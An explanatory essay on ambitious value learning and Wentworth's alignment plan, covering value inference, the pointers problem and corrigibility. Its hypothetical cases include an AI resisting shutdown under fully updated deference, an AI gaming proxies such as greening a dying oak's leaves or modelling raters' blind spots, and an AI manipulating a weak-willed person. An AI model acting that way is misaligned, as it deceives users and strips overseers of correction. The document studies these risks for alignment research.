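# Ambitious value learning as the goal of John Wentworth's alignment plan

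## Before the plan: why behaviour alone does not reveal values (to 2020)

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Writing a goal down by hand tends to go wrong, because even small errors can lead to bad results. In value learning, the AI instead infers the goal from evidence about people, mostly their behaviour. In December 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published "The Plan", which proposed building an AI that learns human values correctly and then optimizes for them. Other researchers had debated that aim for years, and a theorem from 2018 was already an obstacle to it.

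The term "ambitious value learning" comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two things people might mean by an AI that "learns what I want". An ambitious value learner knows a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to go on pursuing them after that person's death. A narrow one learns what the person is trying to do right now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano found the ambitious version appealing in theory but very hard in practice, since it needs answers on matters like population ethics (how to weigh the lives of people who may or may not come to exist), where people are unsure and contradict themselves. He also saw why someone might insist on it, because a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and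 people will eventually want to use those plans. He defended the narrow version by arguing that people's everyday goals already include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want, and that an AI could put all its ingenuity into those goals without settling any deep question about value.

Staying in control is close to what alignment researchers call corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct, change or shut it down and does not work against them, but it might know little about their values. Corrigibility comes up again later as an alternative to human values as the alignment target.

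Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took up Christiano's distinction in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts begun in 2018. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines the ambitious kind as learning an explicit utility function (a numerical score for how things go) from human behaviour, for the AI to maximize. The function should capture what humans care about, so that an AI that optimizes it better than humans can makes the world better for them than they could have made it themselves. To focus on whether this is possible in principle, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data, including data on what a person would do in any simulated environment with fake memories of their life so far. Even under these assumptions, he told a commenter, ambitious value learning was "probably not what we should be aiming for".

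### Inferring a goal from actions

The machine learning version of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores actions, and looks for behaviour that collects a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that the agent is pursuing. To do that, an algorithm needs a model of how rewards turn into behaviour, and the common models all make the agent nearly rational. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard ones, of which the easiest to picture is Boltzmann rationality:

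$$P(\text{action } a \text{ in state } s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. Such an agent makes random mistakes, and big mistakes are rarer than small ones.

People make systematic mistakes. They procrastinate, overrate their own plans and give in to temptation. This hardly matters for an AI that only has to copy people, because it can copy the mistakes too, but it matters a great deal for an ambitious value learner, which is supposed to do better than the people it learned from. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations.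 He thought the problem was wide open. More accurate prediction doesn't help, since a perfect predictor only gives you a perfect mimic. Any improvement on human performance has to come from the model of human error, which the AI uses to decide which parts of the behaviour to throw out.

### The theorem

One might hope to learn the errors and the values together, from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. Their setup has three objects:

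- A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the person's action in each state.
- A reward function $R$ gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1.
- A planner $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. All the person's rationality, biases and blunders are in it.

A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning a person with values $R$ and way of planning $p$ would act exactly as this person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely, so further observation can't add anything. The observer still has to split $\pi$ into the right planner and the right reward.

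Take someone who picks cake over fruit every evening. There is one state (evening) and there are two actions, and the policy is "cake". Here are four accounts of her:

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake | 1 | 0 | Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward |
| She hates cake and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward |
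| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are |
| She prefers fruit but gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Takes cake if there is any, otherwise the highest reward |

All four explanations predict that she will choose cake tonight, tomorrow and a year from now, but they imply different ways to help her. If she loves cake, an AI should bring her cake. If she hates it or is giving in to temptation, the AI should bring fruit. If she wants nothing, it doesn't need to bring anything.

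In the general case (Theorem 1), for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$ for every reward function. (The theorem also has a converse half: if a planner can produce $\pi$, then some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.) So any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, and therefore with any values, if you are free to choose the planner.

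Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, but the ambiguities they knew about were milder than the one an unknown planner creates. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguities shrink if you watch a rational agent in enough different environments. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough, a learned reward carries over to new ones even when the data don't fully determine it. Watching more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy $\pi$ already covers all of them.

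### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most of the paper is about why Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, fails to rule out a planner that ignores its input. Such a planner seems contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual way to reject contrived explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They then build three degenerate pairs directly out of the policy. Write $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner that always returns $\pi$, $p_g$ for the greedy planner, and $R_\pi$ for the reward function that gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does in each state and 0 to everything else. The pairs are:

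- $(p_\pi, 0)$, the indifferent planner with zero reward. It returns $\pi$ by construction.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the greedy planner with $R_\pi$. In each state the highest reward sits on the action that $\pi$ takes, so the greedy planner takes it.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, the anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward. They define $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so the two minus signs cancel and $\pi$ comes out again.

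In the cake example these are "wants nothing", "loves cake" and "hates cake and chooses perversely".

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair, including the true one, produces the policy $\pi$. The instruction to do this is short, so no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than $\pi$ itself. A few more lines of code also turn a program for $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, and Occam's razor gives no grounds for rejecting them.

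Even if the search somehow found the right pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ would predict the same behaviour with a program only about two minus signs longer. We therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring shorter descriptions.

Theorem 1 and the compatibility of the three pairs are proved outright, but the claims about complexity depend on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the true pair as the single character "0" and make everything else enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state the complexity claims in two versions. The semi-formal version concerns any "reasonable" language, a term with no settled definition. The formal version assumes that the conversions above never add more than $c$ bits. It follows that the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the minimum complexity, and that $(-p, -R)$ is within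 $c$ bits of $(p, R)$. The larger $c$ is, the less this result shows. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, raised this objection to the submitted draft, noting that a large constant would make the degenerate pairs only some of a huge number of "simplest" ones. The same reviewer expected the central claim to hold anyway, which seems right, since a minus sign or a search for the largest value takes so little code.

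The last step, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a realistic account of someone's biases includes a lot of detail that their behaviour doesn't determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in this particular person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when a researcher argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but the main problem doesn't depend on it, because even if the true pair tied for simplest, its negation would be just as simple.

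People have tried to modify Occam's razor so that it rules out degenerate planner-reward pairs. Penalizing long running times as well as long programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring only a simple reward favours that same pair, because its reward is zero everywhere, while requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect there are others that split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires. Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that the regularization methods used in practice in machine learning have the same problem.

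A commenter on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argued that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and that this was enough to reject the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular silly reward function is easy to reject. But he replied that each rejection adds at most one bit of information, and that very many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing in the right one by hand. The commenter doubted that it would take so many. They agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, but they did not agree on whether a few could be enough to find a safe one.

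### What the ambiguity costs

An AI that maximizes the wrong values behaves very differently from one that maximizes the right ones, even if both sets of values predict the same human behaviour. In physics, by contrast, two theories that make identical predictions are equally good for every practical purpose. Armstrong's example, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, is a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require.

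Regret measures the damage: the reward the AI could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Suppose the AI serves cake with probability $q$ and fruit otherwise, and write $R_c$ and $R_f$ for her true rewards:

$$\text{Regret} = \max(R_c, R_f) - \big(q R_c + (1-q) R_f\big)$$

If she likes cake better, this comes to $(1-q)(R_c - R_f)$. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 2 and the regret at most $2(1-q)$. If she likes fruit better, the regret is $q(R_f - R_c)$, at most $2q$. Her behaviour excludes neither case, so the AI risks

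$$2\cdot\max(q,\, 1-q)$$

An AI that always serves cake risks a regret of 2, the maximum. One that serves it nine times in ten risks 1.8. The best policy is to toss a coin, which still risks 1, half the maximum. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general form of this bound for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy such an agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum regret. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the bound to planners, and the NIPS reviewer complained, with some justification, that little in this part of their paper was new.

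The bound is about the worst case, and most people who eat cake every evening presumably like cake. If there is only a 5% chance that she prefers fruit, serving cake has an expected regret of at most 0.1. But the 5% can't have come from watching her, because all four accounts predict the same behaviour. An observer who starts at 5% will still be at 5% after a thousand evenings.

Even a correct decomposition carries a danger, which Armstrong and Mindermann work out in an appendix. Suppose the AI correctly concludes that she prefers fruit and is weak-willed. She is doing worse by her own values than she could, so an AI that can change her behaviour, by manipulation or force, scores higher by doing so than by leaving her alone. The reward function protects her say in the matter only if she values that too and the AI has learned that she does. This is one reason corrigibility has appealed to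 people otherwise sympathetic to value learning.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility that value learning could work. People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time and often agree, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. So people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI needs some of them built in, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set would let it infer the rest from data.

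One possible solution is to look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want money and have worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. She would call in either case, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites. If you could read her algorithm, you could tell which one she has, because one version computes her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But you would have to know that the variable labelled "cards" really stands for cards, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

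Later work has mostly studied how much particular assumptions help. Skalse and Abate find that under the standard models of nearly rational behaviour, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the AI uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. The reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment, which is where an ambitious value learner would have to use it. The assumptions also have to be accurate. They find that a slightly wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the person's biases from data instead of assuming them, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

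Even a correct assumption about how people plan is not enough when they are subject to temptation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value. Psychologists think this fits humans better than the exponential discounting that most algorithms assume. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits afterwards are worth $30$. At home, the person values the whole plan at $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so they buy the membership. At the gym, they value exercising at $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they go home. An exponential discounter would never reverse a plan in this way. In nearly every environment, even an observer with the correct discount function,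 the correct planner and unlimited data would find that the behaviour fits different reward functions, which disagree about what an exponential discounter ought to do. An AI could therefore know exactly how temptation affects the cake eater and still not know what she would choose without it.

Other assumptions let us infer more from behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that someone states an upper limit on how far each observed person falls short of the best possible behaviour. On the scale of the cake example, if her choice loses her at most 0.2, fruit can be at most 0.2 better than cake, so an AI that serves cake risks 0.2 instead of 2. With enough people who fail in different ways, the limits together can identify the rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody in the data comes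 close to it. But the limits don't come from the behaviour itself, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that the person is still finding out what they like and that their average loss shrinks towards zero. An observer can then recover the best action by guessing whatever the person did last, which is $R_\pi$ again. The observer cannot recover the sizes of the rewards without assuming more, for instance that the person's behaviour settles into the Boltzmann pattern. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues instead that the values themselves have a rational structure, so an AI could infer some of them from others without seeing each one in action.

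The newest of these results, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), models a user who keeps choosing among options with uncertain payoffs and may misperceive the results. If the misperception stays the same, the user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different payoffs, and no method that sees only the actions can tell the two apart better than chance. But an observer who can intervene can detect confirmation bias, where people discount bad news about what they already believe in. The observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, and an unbiased user gives it up while a biased one sticks with it. A finite run of forced failures can therefore identify the bias with arbitrarily small error, provided the user was confident enough in the option to begin with. This doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which holds even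 for an observer who already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. The test works because the observer only has to choose between two kinds of user, both of which Biechy and colleagues specified in advance.

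## The 2021 plan: why Wentworth aimed at human values

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. In 2020 Wentworth wrote two posts that start instead from the concepts people and AIs use to describe the world. One describes an obstacle to value learning that remains even if people are perfectly rational. The other gives a reason to think an AI might partly overcome that obstacle without anyone's help.

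### The pointers problem

Suppose someone wants the oak in their garden to be healthy. They can't observe its health. They see green leaves and infer the rest, so the oak's health is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody measures directly. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that nearly everything people value is of this kind. To show that irrationality isn't to blame, he treated the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, who picks the action $A$ with the highest value of

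$$E\big[u(X)\mid do(A)\big]$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's model, $u(X)$ is how good things are by the person's standards, and $E$ averages over what the person thinks might happen after doing $A$. The person sees only their own estimate of $u(X)$.

Suppose an oak's owner values it at 1 if it is healthy and 0 if it is dying, and green leaves make the owner 90% sure that it is healthy. An AI that maximizes the owner's estimate can paint a dying oak's leaves green and score 0.9, even though the owner values a dying oak at 0. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down the worlds where mass graves are in the news but misses the genocides that nobody reported, so the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't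 solve this, because they would have to predict the result of each action.

The AI should aim at the oak itself, not the owner's opinion of it. But "the oak" is a variable in the owner's model of the world, and an AI with a different model may have no such variable. An extreme case is people who want ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts their model, it will predict badly, and if it keeps its own, their values refer to nothing in it. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond." Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

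The same model shows another way in which behaviour fails to determine a person's values. Suppose someone's utility is a sum, $f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots$, where each $X_i$ is the happiness of a different person. A choice that affects only $X_3$ depends only on $f_3$. Even if they chose perfectly all their life, their choices would therefore not show how much they care about strangers they could never affect, though most people do care about such strangers.

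### Concepts that different minds share

Matching the variables would be much easier if people and AIs divided up the world in the same way. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept, such as "tree", that many different minds would come to use in the same environment. Wentworth argues that such concepts should exist because only a small summary of an object matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in an oak affects things a mile away, but the noise of everything in between drowns out the effect. A mind with limited memory therefore does best to keep the summary and drop the rest. In *The Plan* (2023), a later version of his plan, he treats it as an open question which structures different minds converge on and how to detect them inside a trained system.

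His main evidence was that neural networks of various designs, trained only to predict, often have a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons that responds to trees. He gave another argument in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022). There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of a million bits each. To learn by brute force which of them show apples, a child would need a label for every one, yet babies learn the word from one or two examples. They must already have strong expectations about which concepts are likely to have words. This is good evidence that people share such expectations, but an AI might not.

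Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asked whether an AI could pick up human values in the same way if developers simply carried on as they were. That would take two stages:

- An AI trained to predict the world forms a simple internal representation of human values. He put this at about 70%.
- Developers then train it on data about what people want, such as ratings, and the AI uses the representation it already has. He gave this 10–20%, assuming the first stage worked.

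Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

The second stage gets such low odds because ratings are only a proxy for what people want. Suppose raters overlook a hidden harm in 5 cases out of 100. An AI that predicts ratings from its concept of human values gets those 5 wrong, while one that models the raters, including their blind spots, gets all 100 right. Training rewards correct predictions, so with enough clean data it favours the AI that models the raters. If the raters' mistakes were random, neither AI could predict them and the two would tie. Wentworth therefore hoped for data good enough to lead the AI to its concept of values but too noisy for it to work out how the ratings come about. He warned that such data might not exist. Developers could try many training objectives and keep the AIs that seem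 to behave well, but this has the same problem, because an AI can seem to behave well without doing so.

Replying to reviewers of the post, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident that the values themselves are, because cultures disagree about values far more than about trees. An AI might therefore learn what a tree is without learning how much it matters. One reviewer said that "human values" could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which the reviewer wouldn't recognize even after ten examples. The reviewer said it could also mean whatever people use the phrase for, which an AI can learn from text but which is full of contradictions and displays of virtue. Another reviewer thought that a ready-made concept would reduce the number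 of labelled examples an AI needs, though not to zero, and that someone would still have to supply a model of how the labels relate to the values, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be unavoidable.

### Agency first, then values

Wentworth published *The Plan* in December 2021. He proposed to resolve the field's basic confusions about agency (what it is for something to have goals and act on them) and then do ambitious value learning, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess was that AGI was only 10 to 15 years away. He would change strategy only if AGI were no more than about 18 to 24 months away, which he thought was enough time to build something from whatever theory he had by then.

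By confusion he meant that researchers don't know which questions to ask or which details they can safely ignore, so they can't tell whether a new method brings them closer to the goal. Nobody reaches the moon by building gliders with a longer range. The questions he considered open include these:

- Is an *E. coli* bacterium an agent, and does it have a goal?
- How can we tell whether one agent is trying to help another?
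- Given a scan of a person and their surroundings, accurate to the atom, and unlimited computing power, how would we calculate what the person values?
- What is the "type signature" of human values?

The question about the scan assumes more evidence than the theorem does, because a scan records how the person thinks as well as what they do. Wentworth still thought nobody knew how to answer it.

In programming, a function's type signature is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. A function that counts the letters in a word, for example, takes text and returns a whole number. Filan suggested that human values take in a whole world and return a number. Wentworth objected that the inputs are variables in a person's model of the world. The world was made of quantum fields long before anyone's model contained them, so quantum fields can't be what people's values are about.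 He also didn't think human values were a utility function, as he had written in *Alignment By Default*. Shah had defined ambitious value learning as learning a utility function, so Wentworth was aiming at something broader, and he couldn't yet say what kind of object it was.

Wentworth planned to work on abstraction first. He hoped to build a "thermometer" for it, a tool that could detect whether a neural network has a concept of trees or of human values. He then planned to develop theorems about why evolved and trained systems so often have features such as separate, specialized parts. Based on the rate of progress at the time and a gut feeling, he expected that the field would know which questions to ask in about five years or less.

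That was optimistic, given how slowly this kind of theory had advanced during years of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wentworth attributed the slow progress to MIRI's focus. He thought it had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, when it should have studied agents in general, including bacteria and markets. Scott Garrabrant, who worked on this theory at MIRI, disagreed in the comments. He thought the two projects were similar enough that Wentworth should lower his odds at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long on Wentworth's project without success, though he didn't consider that a large change. Wentworth largely agreed, and added that much of his better than even chance came from work he expected other people to do. Without a breakdown, that estimate is hard to treat as more than a statement of confidence.

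### The case for the target

*The Plan* has only two sentences on why the research should lead to ambitious value learning. Wentworth writes that it is the best-case outcome and jokes that it has "ambitious" in the name.

Wentworth argued for this more fully when Filan asked why people couldn't just tell an AI what they want, such as a recipe for a new material. He answered that they would forget to add that it mustn't cover the earth in solar panels to power the process, and that the list of such conditions is endless. An AI designed to have little effect on the world would avoid the solar panels, but it would also make as little of the material as possible and try to stop people from founding new industries on it. This is a good argument that instructions plus caution aren't enough for very large tasks. It doesn't rule out an AI that keeps letting people correct it, and Wentworth told Filan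 that he would gladly settle for corrigibility if it turned out to be real.

*Alignment By Default* argues that an AI that has learned to look as if it does what people want will design a successor that is even better at looking that way, so a small error can grow with each generation. An AI that pursues a basically correct model of human values would pass that model on instead. A reviewer complained that Wentworth had searched harder for flaws in rival methods than in his own. Wentworth replied that he had compared each method at its best. But that comparison covers only how good success would be, not how likely it is, and he gave this path about a 10% chance.

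Wentworth also told Filan that other targets have broadly the same hard problems, but that ambitious value learning makes them harder to ignore. That is a reason for researchers to think about human values even if the first powerful AI ends up with a different goal. Most of the detailed argument in *The Plan* supports studying abstraction, which he expected to help with many alignment problems, so someone could accept that argument and still choose another target.

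### An easier strategy?

Wentworth knew of only one possibly easier strategy without a probably fatal flaw, which he called a Simulated Long Reflection. Developers would use AI to imitate humans who work on the alignment problem for a very long time. If the imitation is accurate, the result should be at least as good as what those people would have achieved themselves. He gave three reasons for not working on it:

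- An understanding of agency in general would apply to whatever kind of AI comes along, even one very different from the language models of the time.
- The imitation will work better if the people it copies have already made progress on alignment.
- His gut feeling was that machine learning wouldn't imitate people accurately enough until it was too late.

He thought people were most likely to disagree about the last of these, and he offered no evidence for it. The other two are reasons to study agency now, whatever the eventual target.

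Wentworth was much harsher about a related proposal, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. To prove a theorem, he might ask three copies for a lemma each, and they might split up the lemmas in turn. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he saw plenty of problems with it. A commenter proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and can ask ten questions of the level below. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity.

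Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expected it to fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. Joe Collman objected in the comments that office politics comes largely from conflicting interests, whereas copies of one person share all their unselfish values and could organize themselves however they liked. Wentworth replied that the person at the top may not be able to distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fraud, or to identify someone who can, and that no number of assistants can fix this. Collman thought this mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient. He said it could spend over 99% of its effort on checking, and could copy a hand-picked team instead of one person, with the team passing each question to a whole simulated scientific community. Wentworth answered that if the team doesn't know in advance what to check for, they won't learn what they missed by watching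 HCH. He admitted that the same is true of human thinking in general, but argued that a faithful simulation of people does no worse than the people would have done, while any departure from it may add errors that nobody notices. This is a good reason to prefer the plain simulation, but it doesn't show that a careful HCH would fail.

Mark Xu thought Wentworth had misunderstood the purpose of HCH. Xu said it was meant to let humans keep up with what the AI systems they are training know, and that in the worst case it fails even at that. Wentworth pointed out that Christiano himself had compared HCH to a human thinking for a long time, and argued that keeping up with an AGI would be even harder.

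### Control instead of values

Koen Holtman's candidate for the easier strategy was to keep AI controllable, for instance by making it myopic, so that it optimizes only for the near future. He thought researchers were close to resolving the major confusions about this approach. Jon Garcia replied that control might well be easier but wouldn't last. He argued that sooner or later someone would tamper with an AI's time horizon, and that without human values to correct it, a sufficiently intelligent system could drift in ways no human would notice. He wanted value learning built in as an extra safeguard. Holtman answered that someone could tamper with value learning too, so that an AI learned only the values of a small group who wanted to rule everyone else. Since tampering threatens both approaches, Garcia's remaining argument is that value learning would guard against drift, which holds only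 if the learned values are stable and correct.

### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

In January 2022 Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, published *New year, new research agenda post* (Steiner, 2022), which he said Wentworth's agenda had influenced. Like Wentworth, he wanted to solve value learning before anyone builds superintelligent AI, but he started from people, whereas Wentworth started from agents in general. He wrote that humans are physical systems with no essence of value inside them, so anyone who wants to satisfy their values has to choose how to model them. He wanted people's own preferences to guide that choice.

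In his sketch, which assumes unlimited computing power, the AI generates a huge variety of models of the world, each with a claim about what someone values. It scores them by how simple they are, how well they predict, and how well they fit some labelled examples. It then looks in the best models for the person's preferences about how they are modelled. A smoker's behaviour, for example, fits a model in which they want cigarettes, but the smoker may want others to treat the smoking as an addiction. The AI adjusts its scoring rules to match these preferences and repeats the process.

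Steiner argued for aiming at human values in more detail than Wentworth did. If an AI assumes that people can't be manipulated, it will manipulate them, because it will conclude that they value whatever they rate highly after being deceived. To avoid this, the AI needs to know which influences people would reject, which depends on their values. Steiner expected other shortcuts to fail in similar ways, until solving value learning became quicker than patching each failure. But he also admitted to some idealism, and thought that less principled methods could work.

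He listed ten groups of questions where his sketch needed "a miracle", including how to translate between an AI's concepts and a person's, and which human choices the AI should treat as mistakes from the start. The answer to the last question affects every later step, because the AI can learn how the smoker wants to be modelled only by using its existing rules to interpret what the smoker says and does. If those rules lead the AI to treat the wish to quit as mere talk, another round of learning may only confirm them.

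## The target is widened: corrigibility and the AI's own concepts (2022–2023)

*The Plan − 2022 Update*, which Wentworth posted in December 2022, a year after the original plan, kept ambitious value learning as the main long-term target but no longer treated it as the only goal for the first superhuman AIs. His candidates for those systems included human values, corrigibility, "Do What I Mean" (following instructions as the person intended them) and human mimicry. He now saw the choice among them as a largely empirical question about which targets an AI's own internal concepts can express. A candidate could pass if researchers found a robust mathematical formulation of it or found the concept inside a trained AI.

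Corrigibility prompted the change, but Wentworth denied that he was now targeting it. He had only come to think it might be a coherent concept. Two months earlier, in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he had written that corrigibility was probably a better target than human values, if it was coherent at all. A commenter on the December update preferred Do What I Mean, arguing that any advanced agent constantly has to translate rough descriptions into detailed models, so it should already have the concepts needed to interpret an instruction. Wentworth largely accepted this but wondered how safe such a target would be.

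The change made no difference to his daily research, because he had always chosen problems by looking for bottlenecks that many plans share, rather than by working backwards from one target. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would work, but fast prototyping and a way to see the electric fields inside a material would have helped with almost any design. Wentworth thought that understanding abstraction was a bottleneck of this kind, since an AI's concepts have to be found and translated whatever the target is. As evidence, he pointed out that Christiano and Garrabrant had arrived at roughly the same problem from other directions by early 2022. He did come to care a little less about the type signature of values and a little more about the algorithms that optimize for them.

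### The case for taking corrigibility seriously

Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility because he doubted that it was a single concept. Lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks. MIRI had also tried to formalize it and found that it clashed with expected utility maximization. An agent that ranks outcomes by a fixed score has a reason to stop people from changing the score, because the altered agent would do worse by the original score.

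He had also expected value learning to supply the useful parts of corrigibility. People want an AI that helps them solve their own problems and sometimes follows their judgment even when it thinks they are being foolish, so an AI that has learned their values will do both. On this view, the AI's picture of human values only has to be right enough about such matters initially for people to correct the rest.

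Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, turned this argument around in a conversation with Wentworth. If people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to target their values must also solve the mathematical problems of expressing corrigibility. Wentworth cautioned that this was his own takeaway, and perhaps not what Yudkowsky meant. The argument is a good reason not to treat corrigibility as a detour, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is an easier target than values or a safer first one. It also matters less if AIs can learn the concept from data, as they learn "tree", without anyone writing down its mathematics.

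Wentworth then found an older argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might be a natural concept, in *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on the alignment website Arbital. Suppose an AI has to build a second AI and knows that it is itself prone to error. It would want the second AI to behave as if its design might contain mistakes that an outside force is trying to fix, and to check drastic actions with that force even when its calculations strongly favour them. Aliens building an AI would want the same. So corrigibility might have a core that doesn't depend on the details of what humans value and is much simpler than human values. Yudkowsky was wary of relying on this core because, if nobody can formalize it, it is hard to test whether an AI that seems corrigible will stay that way as it becomes more intelligent. He also wanted specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button,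 with the general principle as a second line of defence.

A commenter on Wentworth's update thought the argument was circular. If corrigibility isn't a natural concept, AIs in general won't use it when they build other AIs. They will use value learning or something more direct, so there will be no examples of corrigibility from outside human culture to generalize from. Another commenter suggested that the natural concept is "the best second AI I could make", which might be value learning. These are fair objections to the argument as a proof, because although every fallible builder has to guard against its own mistakes, different builders might do so in different ways. Wentworth claimed only that the argument made it plausible that corrigibility is a natural concept.

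### Fully updated deference

The main obstacle in the older work on corrigibility is called fully updated deference. One way to make an AI accept being shut down is to leave it uncertain about its goal and tell it that people know the goal better than it does. When people try to shut it down, the AI should conclude that it has made a mistake.

Suppose the AI thinks its true goal is equally likely to be A or B, and that people know which. It has these options:

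- Pick one goal and pursue it now. This scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.5.
- Let people shut it down and pursue the true goal themselves. They know the goal but are less capable, so this scores 0.8.
- Stay on, watch people until it knows the goal, and then pursue it. Allowing for the delay, this scores 0.95.

The AI lets people shut it down if the last option is unavailable, but otherwise it prefers to stay on. Because it can foresee this preference, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn most by taking its programmers apart. If the AI is still uncertain after learning what it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts.

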